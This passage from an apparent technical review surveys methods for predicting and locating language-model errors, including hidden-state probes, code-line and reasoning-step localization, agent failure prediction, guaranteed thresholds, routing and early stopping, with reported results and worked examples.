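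The same labels can be used for several comparisons. Comparing the probe with P(True) and token probability shows whether it is worth having. A classifier given only the topic, task type and format of each question shows how much of the probe's score a shortcut could explain, and Dubanowska and colleagues recommend such a check for every new detector. If there are enough labels, training a new probe on some of them and testing both probes on the rest shows whether the old probe transfers poorly or the new questions are just harder.

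The simplest test of whether a probe relies on the model's self-judgement is to ask the model whether each answer is correct, then compute the probe's AUROC on only the answers the model endorses. These answers all have the same yes-or-no verdict, so the verdict can't help the probe distinguish them, although its strength still might. An application that already discards rejected answers needs the probe for this group. A probe that does well overall but close to chance here mostly reproduces P(True) while requiring more resources.

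A good ranking doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. In a related result, *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to mark false passages in text tended to reproduce the error rate of their training data. One model, trained on data in which 96% of the examples contained an error, flagged far too much on datasets where errors were rare. Comparing the share of answers that a probe flags with the share that are wrong takes no extra labels. If the two don't match but the ranking has held up, a new threshold may be enough to fix the problem.

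## Can failures be located inside long answers and reasoning?

A single score works poorly for long answers because most of them are partly right. If a biography makes 20 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 36%. A predictor that scores the whole text would have to flag most such biographies, and readers still wouldn't know which sentence to check. Programs and long derivations can also fail because of a single wrong operator or step.

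Scoring parts of an answer or its reasoning requires labels for those parts, which are harder to get than a label for the whole. To get them, researchers have looked up names and dates on the web, repaired faulty programs to see what had to change, and had models continue their reasoning many times from each step.

### Invented names and dates

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented entities, such as names, dates, places and citations. An entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so a probe can score it while the model is writing, whereas a claim usually has to be extracted afterwards. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labeled each entity in the training texts as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the last two labels both counted as invented.

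The probe gives every token i a probability p_i of belonging to an invented entity, and an entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. If a model writes that the Suez Canal opened "in 1859", perhaps only the token "59" is wrong, and an average over the phrase would dilute it. The training loss reflects this:

(1 − ω) · Σ_i w_i · BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i in s)

BCE is the cross-entropy between a label and a probability. The label y_s is 1 if entity s is invented, and y_i is 1 for every token inside an invented entity. The weight w_i is ten times as large for tokens in entities as for other tokens. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe is first trained to give every token of an invented entity a high score, and later to give at least one token a high score. For real entities, it is trained from start to finish to give every token a low score.

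The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact prompts call for long factual answers, and HealthBench prompts are medical and were not in the training data. The last column is for a probe trained together with LoRA adapters.

| Dataset | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
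| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (whole answers) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Part of the gap comes from the probes' training on about 25,000 labelled answers, since the entropy scores used no labels. The gap can also disappear on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

The labels are a bigger worry. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling method detected 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. By Menon and colleagues' formula, random label errors at those rates would keep even a perfect predictor's AUROC below about 0.83, whatever the share of invented entities. The LongFact probes scored 0.87 and 0.90. Either the labels are cleaner on real answers than on the planted errors, or the probes have learned to reproduce some of the labeller's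 mistakes. The second is quite possible, because the labeller marks a real but obscure name as invented if its search finds too little about it, and a probe could learn to flag obscure names.

Much of what the probes detect doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. In tests of LoRA probes for five models from four families, a probe's AUROC typically changed by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text by another model. Probes on larger models were better detectors, and every probe did better on text by smaller models. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a large verifier can use its greater knowledge to judge another model's answers. It also reduces the need for new labels, since a probe for Mistral-Small-24B worked about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers as on Mistral's own.

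Training on short answers is a poor substitute for training on labelled long ones. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia.

Even the best probe makes too many mistakes to rely on alone. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the LoRA probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of invented ones on LongFact. In a text with 45 real entities and 5 invented ones, it would flag four or five real ones and three or four invented ones. Some errors also contain no invented entity. "Brunel designed the Suez Canal" names a real engineer and a real canal, and only the relation between them is false.

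### Lines of code

Tests can show that a program is wrong without showing where. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) located the faulty parts by repairing programs. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote solutions to 1,775 problems. When a solution failed its tests, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet tried to fix it with as few changes as possible. Gros and Devanbu kept the smallest repair that passed and labeled the tokens it changed as wrong, along with any line containing one.

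In one of GPT-4o's programs, the only wrong token was a ">=", but such cases are not typical of hard problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, repairs replaced an average of 46% of the tokens in GPT-4o's faulty programs, so labels based on these repairs show what was rewritten more than where the error was.

The probe compresses each token's hidden state to 32 numbers, takes the maximum of each number over the line's tokens, and applies a logistic regression. GPT-4o's hidden states aren't available, so the probe uses those of a Qwen model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters run on GPT-4o's code. The comparison method generates five more programs and scores each token by the share of them that keep it. The table gives AUROCs for finding wrong lines. RepoCod consists of functions from real GitHub projects, and the probes tested on it were trained only on the other three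 datasets.

| Method | GPT-4o, all datasets | GPT-4o, RepoCod | Qwen, all datasets | Qwen, RepoCod |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence for each line | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Resampling | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Probe, 0.5B reader | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe, 7B reader | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The probes did best on the mixture of datasets, but resampling was clearly better on the realistic code that the probes had not trained on. Scores on the mixture probably overstate how well the probes find wrong lines. GPT-4o solved 85% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, and 24% of those in RepoCod, so identifying which dataset a program belongs to gives a probe a lot of information about how many of the program's lines are wrong. Dubanowska and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in RAGTruth.

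### The step where reasoning fails

The best response to a wrong answer after a long chain of reasoning depends on why the model failed. If the problem is beyond the model's ability, a stronger model is needed. If the model failed by chance, it could try again, and if one step ruined a good attempt, it could go back to that step. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether these cases can be distinguished using the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems.

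They divided each reasoning trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. At the start and after roughly every second step, they had the model continue eight or sixteen times and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. This share estimates V_t, the chance of success from step t. The best chance at that step or later is

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

For traces that ended in a wrong answer, the paper distinguishes three types:

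- In a *capability gap*, V* is at most 0.1 from the start.
- In a *PIT*, V* starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through. The step where this happens is the PIT step.
- In a *near miss*, V* stays above 0.1 to the end.

Suppose the successes out of eight at steps 0 to 5 are 5, 4, 0, 3, 0 and 0. The PIT step is step 4, because successes stay at zero from there on. The zero at step 2 doesn't count, because the model's chances recovered at step 3. A PIT step therefore need not be the first mistake.

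The main predictor, the confidence probe, is a small transformer that reads the hidden states step by step and is trained to predict whether the final answer is right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks and where the answer appears, scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The difference is statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance as the minimum for concluding that a probe uses the hidden states.

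For the 8B model, the probe missed 81% of PITs and 47% of near misses, giving them at least a 0.5 probability of being correct. It missed capability gaps about as often as PITs. Some of these misses result from the cut-off, since most of the traces were correct and a calibrated probe rarely goes below 0.5. After controls for length, answer position, difficulty and the initial chance of success, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a PIT than a near miss with the 8B model, but only 3.7 points more likely with the 4B model.

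One explanation is that the model's outputs are still uncertain in a near miss, where some continuations reach the right answer. After a PIT step, nearly every continuation fails, so the outputs may show little uncertainty. PITs would then resemble the confident errors that output signals miss, although continuations can also fail in different ways.

A probe trained on the success rates of continuations used the same layers and reversed the order, so the hidden states alone don't explain this weakness. The confidence probe scored a random PIT higher than a random near miss 76% of the time, while the continuation probe did so 40% of the time. The two probes also differed in design, so their different training labels may not fully explain the reversal.

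Finding the PIT step was much harder than finding wrong answers. PIT steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the trace's length is a strong baseline. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to pick the PIT step from a completed trace and counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps. On 2,289 PITs from the 4B model, the probe failed to beat the length rule in all ten training runs. The average of five probes beat it under one of two training settings. For the 8B model, they tested a different probe, which did worse than the length rule in all five runs.

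Noisy labels could explain part of this. If 20% of continuations from a step would succeed, eight tries will all fail 17% of the time, and the step will look hopeless. Another possible cause is that, for about half the traces, the hidden state saved for the last step came from an earlier step. A better probe might therefore still find the PIT step. For now, generating continuations is more dependable. A search using stored continuations came within two steps of the PIT step for 80% of PITs, checking an average of 6.6 points per trace. The same continuations had been used to define the PIT steps, however, so the 80% figure is optimistic.

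### Detecting an error and predicting a failure

A model can recover from an error or fail after a correct start. Predicting whether the final answer will be correct therefore requires estimating what the model will do next, as well as whether it has already made an error.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) separated these tasks in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* by planting errors in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 items at $4 each, then the price after a 25% discount. The conversation already contains the first result, but the researchers have changed it from $48 to $49. The model may continue with the wrong number or notice the error and recompute. Other planted errors used the wrong operation or unit, multiplied a result by ten, or confused a percentage with its remainder.

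The test used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, plus Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning. A linear probe distinguished altered from unaltered conversations with an AUROC above 0.98 for every model, while the best output signal for each scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The probe also detected kinds of error it had not been trained on, with AUROCs above 0.91. But among the altered conversations, its score didn't predict which alterations would turn a right final answer into a wrong one, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

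The two results are compatible. Suppose half of all conversations contain a planted error, and the final answer is wrong in 60% of those and 20% of the others. A perfect error detector would predict failure with an AUROC of 0.71 across all conversations. It would give every conversation with an error the same score, so its AUROC among those would be 0.5.

Hidden states may still contain information about recovery despite the near-chance results, because the probe was trained to recognise planted errors, not failures. The test was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition, and the models solved only 23% to 31% of the unaltered ones. At most 27 right answers per model could have become wrong, so each failure AUROC has a margin of error of at least ±0.13.

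The low accuracy may also explain why final accuracy didn't improve when Goel and colleagues had the models regenerate the altered step. Most of the wrong answers probably had causes other than the planted error. Regenerating the step did reduce the share of conversations in which the probe raised an alarm, from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%.

Errors inserted by hand may also differ from those a model makes itself. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2024), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, trained probes to find spans of text that the supplied source material did not support. The probes were reliable on the kind of data they were trained on, but transferred poorly from inserted errors to natural ones and from one task to another.

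### Agents that work in many steps

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task over many turns using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Recognising early that a run will fail would save the compute needed to finish it, and several papers report AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94 for predicting which runs will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) argues that predictors can reach such scores mostly by recognising hard tasks.

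As with Kirin's logic questions, the remedy is to compare successes and failures on the same task. An ordinary AUROC includes few such comparisons. In the main collections of runs, at most 0.07% of the pairs used to compute it were two runs of the same task by the same model.

The table compares the ordinary AUROC with one that uses only those same-task pairs. The runs come from three Llama 3 models fixing software issues. Each of the first four rows includes only runs that lasted at least as long as the row indicates. The last row shows a predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate, without using any information from the run itself.

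| Predictor | Ordinary AUROC | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in the first 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Behaviour in the first 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Behaviour in the first 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Behaviour in the first 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Task's failure rate only | 0.95 | 0.50 |

For runs by the stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same-task AUROC was still about 0.50 after 20 turns. In a comparison of 17 models on another benchmark, weaker models' failures were easier to predict. The same-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest.

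Hidden states didn't help much in predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that had attempted 500 software tasks ten times each. After one to ten turns, the average same-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. The Laguna test had enough data to make a value above about 0.55 unlikely, though it left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens. The hidden states did identify the software project almost perfectly, which would help a probe in an ordinary test that compares attempts at different tasks.

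*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much better results for probes on smaller models. In TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, the AUROC after the first round was 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 after one round to 0.90 after three. These AUROCs compare runs on different tasks, so the probes may succeed partly by detecting which tasks are hard. The models are also weaker, and their failures may be easier to predict. Comparing runs on the same task would show how much each explanation contributes.

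Early prediction is also hard for agents that search the web. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, stated confidence predicted failure with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of four token-probability scores exceeded 0.60. All were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and combining them didn't help.

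Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a line it later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is correct. Before an agent's last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15, and five steps afterwards it was between 0.3 and 0.5. The final AUROC of 0.85 is still calculated across different questions, so it too may partly reflect differences in difficulty.

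The early predictors are far from good enough for deciding whether to stop a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded Laguna runs under fixed token budgets and found that stopping runs early would increase the number of solved tasks only if the same-task AUROC after five turns were about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing which tasks are easy was much more useful. With a budget of two million tokens, Qwen3.6 solved 162 tasks when they were ordered by another model's success rates and each task's average token use, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. The token averages came from Qwen's own recorded runs, so a new system would have to estimate them. Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting a research agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening partway through.

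## What does it take to use a failure predictor in deployment?

A failure predictor changes an outcome only if someone acts on its score. The simplest action is to send the answer to a reviewer. Let q be the probability that the answer is wrong, C_e the cost of letting an error through and C_r the cost of a review. Under Chow's rule, a review that corrects every error is worthwhile when

q · C_e > C_r

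If an error costs $20 and a review costs $2, the cut-off for sending an output to review is a 10% chance of error. If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors sent to them, the cut-off rises to 12.5%. In the moderation study by Bachar and colleagues, the cut-off was about 64%.

### Base rates

Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each of two base models.

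| | One answer in five is wrong | One answer in fifty is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 120 | 12 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 | 196 |
| Precision | 43% | 6% |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 11% | 1% |

In both cases a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.6/0.2, or 3. Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 3 to 49, or 6%.

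At the prices above, reviewing the weaker model's 280 flagged answers costs $560 and prevents $2,400 of errors. For the stronger model, reviewing 208 flagged answers costs $416 and prevents only $240 of errors. A predictor can therefore start to cost more than it saves when the operator switches to a better base model, even if its AUROC stays the same. A stricter flagging rule might make it profitable again, but would catch fewer errors.

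Precision is also an average over all flagged answers. Among the weaker model's flagged answers, those closest to the threshold might be wrong only 5% of the time, and reviewing them would lose money even though reviewing the whole group is profitable. The operator should compare C_r/C_e with the error rate near the threshold, which requires reasonably calibrated scores.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

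Some operators can't quantify the harm from errors but can set a limit, such as at most 1% errors among accepted answers. They could look for a threshold that meets the limit on labelled answers held out from training, but the true error rate may be higher because those answers are only a sample.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this with a binomial bound. If k of the n accepted answers are wrong, the upper bound b on the true error rate solves

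Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

If the true error rate were b, the probability of a sample with so few errors would be δ. For 300 accepted answers with no errors and δ = 0.05, the equation becomes (1 − b)^300 = 0.05. This gives b = 0.0099, so the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to 1.6%. If the threshold accepts half of all answers, finding 300 accepted ones takes about 600 labels.

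This calculation holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. If an operator tries many thresholds, it is more likely that one will pass by luck. To correct for this, Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure sorts the m labelled answers by confidence, runs a binary search over about log₂ m thresholds, and divides δ by that number. With 1,000 labelled answers, the search tries ten thresholds, and the bound for 300 error-free answers rises from 1.0% to 1.8%.

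One test applied the procedure to a CIFAR-10 classifier with an error rate of about 6.5%, using softmax confidence, roughly 5,000 labelled images and δ = 0.001. With the error limit set at 1%, the system accepted 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The bound holds for any confidence score, but a bad score leaves fewer answers to accept. The bound also depends on correct labels. If an automatic judge marks half of the wrong answers as correct, a 1% bound on the errors it reports allows a true error rate of 2%.

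*Conformal risk control*, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offers a different kind of guarantee. It needs a loss between 0 and some maximum B that never increases as the threshold gets stricter. Silent failure is such a loss: it is 1 if an answer is both wrong and accepted, and 0 otherwise. Let R̂(τ) be the average loss on n labelled answers at threshold τ. The rule picks the most lenient threshold with

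n/(n + 1) · R̂(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 labelled answers, B = 1 and a limit α of 5%, at most 49 of the answers may be silent failures. The expected loss on the next answer is then at most 5%, provided the labelled and new answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set could produce a threshold with an 8% failure rate if others produce lower ones. The limit is also a share of all questions, so if the system accepts half of them, a silent failure rate of 5% means that 10% of the accepted answers are wrong.

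Selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, doesn't meet the condition because it can rise or fall as the threshold becomes more lenient. In the opening ten-answer example, it was 0% for the first two answers, 33% for three and 14% for seven. A search for the most lenient threshold that keeps selective risk under 15% would accept seven answers, but only because the four answers after the error are right. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition their rule can miss its target by almost any amount.

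This matters in practice because published methods have used such searches. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where an earlier method of this type exceeds its limit. Their own method starts from a cautious threshold and searches only a limited number of answers beyond it. Suppose the cautious threshold is known to accept half of all answers, with 4% of them wrong, and the limit is 10%. With 1,000 calibration answers, the better of their two formulas lets the search go 33 answers further. The guarantee is sound, but most of the coverage still comes from the cautious threshold.

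Another solution is to test thresholds from strictest to most lenient and stop at the first failure, which avoids dividing δ. Kotte (2026) did this in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* for six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The best of three bounds certified a threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit.

Often the base model was simply wrong too often. If a model's error rate is μ and the limit is α, the system must withhold at least

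(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers, however good the predictor. With 24% errors and a 10% limit, that is 15.6%. Withholding 156 wrong answers out of 1,000 leaves 84 errors among 844, or 10%. On a set of open-domain questions that Kotte's models got wrong 80% of the time, the minimum was 78%. An operator can do this calculation before building anything.

### When the questions change

A threshold certified on one kind of question has no guarantee on another. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets in 16 tests, and the error rate among released answers exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of them. Thresholds that adjusted after each answer also failed in 14. The models' average loss on the new datasets was 40% to 84%, so staying within the limit would have required withholding at least a third of the answers.

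Adaptive thresholds did better than fixed ones when questions changed gradually. In tests that followed the order of the source data, a fixed threshold broke the limit in 15 of 25 cases and an adaptive one in only one. Oddly, the update formula printed in the paper makes the threshold more lenient after an error, but the good result suggests that this is a misprint and that the code was correct.

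Kotte also proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary change if it releases some answers and receives correctness labels only for those. A monitor that also received labels for withheld answers stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers by withholding any answer it couldn't certify. This is a reason to label some withheld answers as well as some released ones.

### Running costs and upkeep

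The table compares five ways to get a score. Each needs a few hundred labelled answers to set a threshold, and the "labels" column lists what it needs beyond that.

| Method | Access | Extra computation | Delay | Labels for training | After a base-model update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | Almost none | Almost none | None | New threshold |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One pass over the question and answer | One short call | None | New threshold |
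| Ten more samples | Text | Ten answers, plus comparisons | About one more answer, if run in parallel | None | New threshold |
| Probe | Hidden states | Almost none | Milliseconds, if built into the server | About a thousand | New labels, probe and threshold |
| Second model as judge | Text | One pass by the second model | One call | None, or thousands if fine-tuned | New threshold |

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, a classifier on token probabilities added 2 milliseconds per answer and a one-layer probe added 111 milliseconds, while SelfCheckGPT needed ten more runs of the model. Most of the probe's 111 milliseconds must be overhead, because computing a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers takes far less than a millisecond.

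Developers can also use a cheap score to decide when to compute a more expensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's probes for detecting misuse, which is a different task from predicting errors. The probes outperformed language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases with middling probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, though the error bars are wide.

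Probes need the most upkeep. A probe's weights apply to particular positions in the hidden state, and these can change meaning whenever a developer retrains the base model. The old probe won't run if the new model's hidden states are a different size, and even if they are the same size, its scores may look plausible but be meaningless. The developer also needs new correctness labels, because the new model gives different answers. Relabeling is easier for questions with reference answers, since a program or a judge can grade the new answers.

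A probe on a separate, fixed reader model avoids part of this work. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes lost little AUROC on text written by other models, so such a probe could keep working after an update to the model that writes the answers. It would still need a new threshold, because the new model's errors may be rarer or harder to detect.

An unchanged model can produce different hidden states for the same input, because graphics processors round numbers differently depending on precision and on how many requests they handle together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran each under the others. Two to nine times as many verdicts changed as the change in accuracy suggested, because verdicts that went from right to wrong were partly offset by others that went from wrong to right. The ranking of answers stayed intact,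 so this matters mainly for answers near the threshold, which a system might flag on one run and accept on the next.

Regular audits can detect larger changes in the error rate. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are wrong, and each month the operator labels a random sample of 300 accepted answers and investigates if seven or more are wrong. About 3% of these audits would raise a false alarm. If the error rate tripled, each audit would have about a 79% chance of detecting the increase.

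### What to do with a flagged answer

Reviewing an answer is one possible response. The system could also withhold it, sample again, retrieve documents or call a stronger model. Suppose a response costs r, fixes a share f of wrong answers and spoils a share s of right ones. Its expected benefit is

q · f · C_e − (1 − q) · s · C_e − r

For example, suppose retrieval fixes half of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones, perhaps by finding an irrelevant page. On answers with a 30% chance of being wrong, it fixes 15 errors per 100 answers and introduces 7. On answers with a 10% chance, it fixes 5 and introduces 9. Retrieval could therefore make the system worse if used on every answer, but would help if used only on those the predictor flags as likely to be wrong.

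The best response depends on the type of error:

- **Sampling again** can help when the model's answers vary, but it will mostly reproduce a self-consistent error.
- **Retrieval** suits missing facts, such as the special definitions in Wu and Xiao's contracts. It won't fix bad arithmetic.
- **A stronger model** helps if it doesn't share the weaker one's mistakes.
- **A person** can check what no model knows, if the person has the time and the sources.
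- **Withholding the answer** requires none of this, but users lose the right answers along with the wrong ones.

A single score doesn't distinguish these cases. Agreement among samples is a partial guide, since more sampling is unlikely to help when every sample repeats the flagged answer.

### Routing and cascades

In a *cascade*, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks doubtful. A *router* chooses the model before any of them answers. Suppose the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and is right 80% of the time, and the detector from the first table flags 28% of its answers. The cascade then costs 0.1 + 0.28 = 0.38 times as much as always using the large model. Out of 1,000 questions, 280 are flagged. If the large model gets 80% of those right, 56 errors remain, and the 80 errors that the detector missed bring the total to 136, for an accuracy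 of 86.4%. If the large model would have scored 90% on its own, the cascade is 3.6 points less accurate and costs 62% less.

*Fly-Swat or Cannon?* (Šakota, Peyrard and West, 2024; first released in 2023) introduced FORC, an early router that chose among four OpenAI models whose prices differed by a factor of 50. A small language model, trained on about 14,000 queries from 14 datasets, estimated each model's chance of solving each query. An optimizer then assigned each query to at most one model to maximize the sum of the chosen models' estimated chances within a budget. On test queries from the same datasets, FORC matched the largest model's performance at 63% lower cost. Savings like this are possible because smaller models can often solve the query. Both the largest model and a smaller one succeeded in 33% of cases, and only a smaller one did in another 11%.

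Later routers have mixed results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 13 large models from eight providers. One router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the best single model, at 31.7% lower cost, and the largest gain in accuracy was about 4%. Both figures come from the router settings that did best on the benchmark, so an operator who had to choose settings in advance would probably see smaller benefits. Several routers failed to match GPT-5 at any setting. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different pool of models.

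*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) found a similar pattern on five tasks. Always using the largest model scored 70.9%, two earlier routers scored 63.7% and 65.4%, and the paper's own router scored 73.6%. *RouterArena* (2025) compared 12 routers and found that commercial ones tended to be more accurate but much more expensive. This conflicts with OpenRouter's poor results, probably because the products and model pools differed.

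Routers seem to choose models mainly by recognizing the kind of question. In a test with 20 small models, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the leading routers did about as well as using the best model for each dataset. When at most three of the 20 models could answer a question, two of the leading routers picked one of those models less than 25% of the time. Failure predictors that detect little besides a question's difficulty are also bad at identifying the few models that can answer it.

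### Stopping generation early

A predictor can also save computation by ending a response once further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict which class the model would choose after writing out its reasoning. If a probe was confident enough, the system returned the probe's prediction without generating any text.

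On 27 text-classification datasets, this cut inference cost by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. Average accuracy rose slightly, because the probe tended to mispredict the model's choice on questions the model would have got wrong. Ashok and May describe the probe's reliability as guaranteed, but they chose the threshold by requiring 90% agreement on a validation set, with no allowance for chance. Their probes could not predict which answers would be wrong, which is harder than predicting what the model will say.

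Other methods check the reasoning as it proceeds. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a probe estimates how likely each intermediate answer is to be correct and stops the model when the estimate is high. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that stopping at 95% probe confidence on MMLU preserved 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026), a similar rule saved 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B with less than a 2% drop in accuracy.

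These comparisons are with letting the model finish. A simpler alternative is to cut off every response after the same number of tokens. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) included a fixed stopping point, which lost more accuracy than its probe on every unfamiliar dataset. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared a token limit with a learned rule more carefully, across 15 combinations of model and task. They tuned both to the same standard: at most 5% of all questions could be "lost", meaning that the model would have answered them correctly with full reasoning but did not with shortened reasoning. The learned rule was a small classifier that used features such as the probabilities of interim answers, which were obtained by prompting the model partway through its reasoning.

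On average, the learned rule saved 22.7% of tokens and the plain limit saved 20.5%. The learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the limit on two maths datasets with Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points less on MMLU-Pro exam questions with all four models tested. Most of the limit's advantage on MMLU-Pro came from stopping long responses early when they would have been wrong anyway.

Correctness was often the wrong training target for deciding when to stop. On the Qwen3 maths tasks, a classifier trained to predict whether the interim answer was right saved 4 to 10 points less than one trained to predict whether stopping would lose a correct final answer. If both the interim and the final answer would be wrong, stopping early loses nothing, but using a failure predictor would keep the model going.

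One of Dong and colleagues' examples shows why agreement between successive answers can mislead. The ages of two people are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question asks how old the older one will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B's interim answers were 99, 99, 112, 119, 109, 109 and 109. A rule that stops after two matching answers would return 99, which is the older person's current age. The right answer, 109, first appeared after 512 of the 1,060 reasoning tokens.

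Generating interim answers also uses tokens. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) separates gross savings, which ignore these tokens, from net savings, which subtract them. In the ages example, stopping after 768 tokens saves 28% gross and 25% net. The gap is much larger if the operator pays to resend the reasoning with each request. With 14 checks per question, the learned rule lost its advantage on the Qwen3 maths tasks once a resent token cost 3% to 8% as much as a generated one.

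The saving also has to repay the cost of collecting training data. *Doomed from the Start* gives the number of runs needed to break even as

N = C_data / (s · C − C_mon)

where C_data is the one-time cost, C the usual cost of a run, s the share saved and C_mon the cost of monitoring a run. In Dong and colleagues' test on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, training data took about 700,000 tokens, and the learned rule saved about 170 tokens per question more than the plain limit. It therefore needed about 4,150 questions to break even, not counting the cost of labels.

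On a server running Qwen3-8B, average response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens. But rules tuned on one task and used on another lost more than 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Retuning on the new task fixed all 18 pairs.

### Effects on users and reviewers

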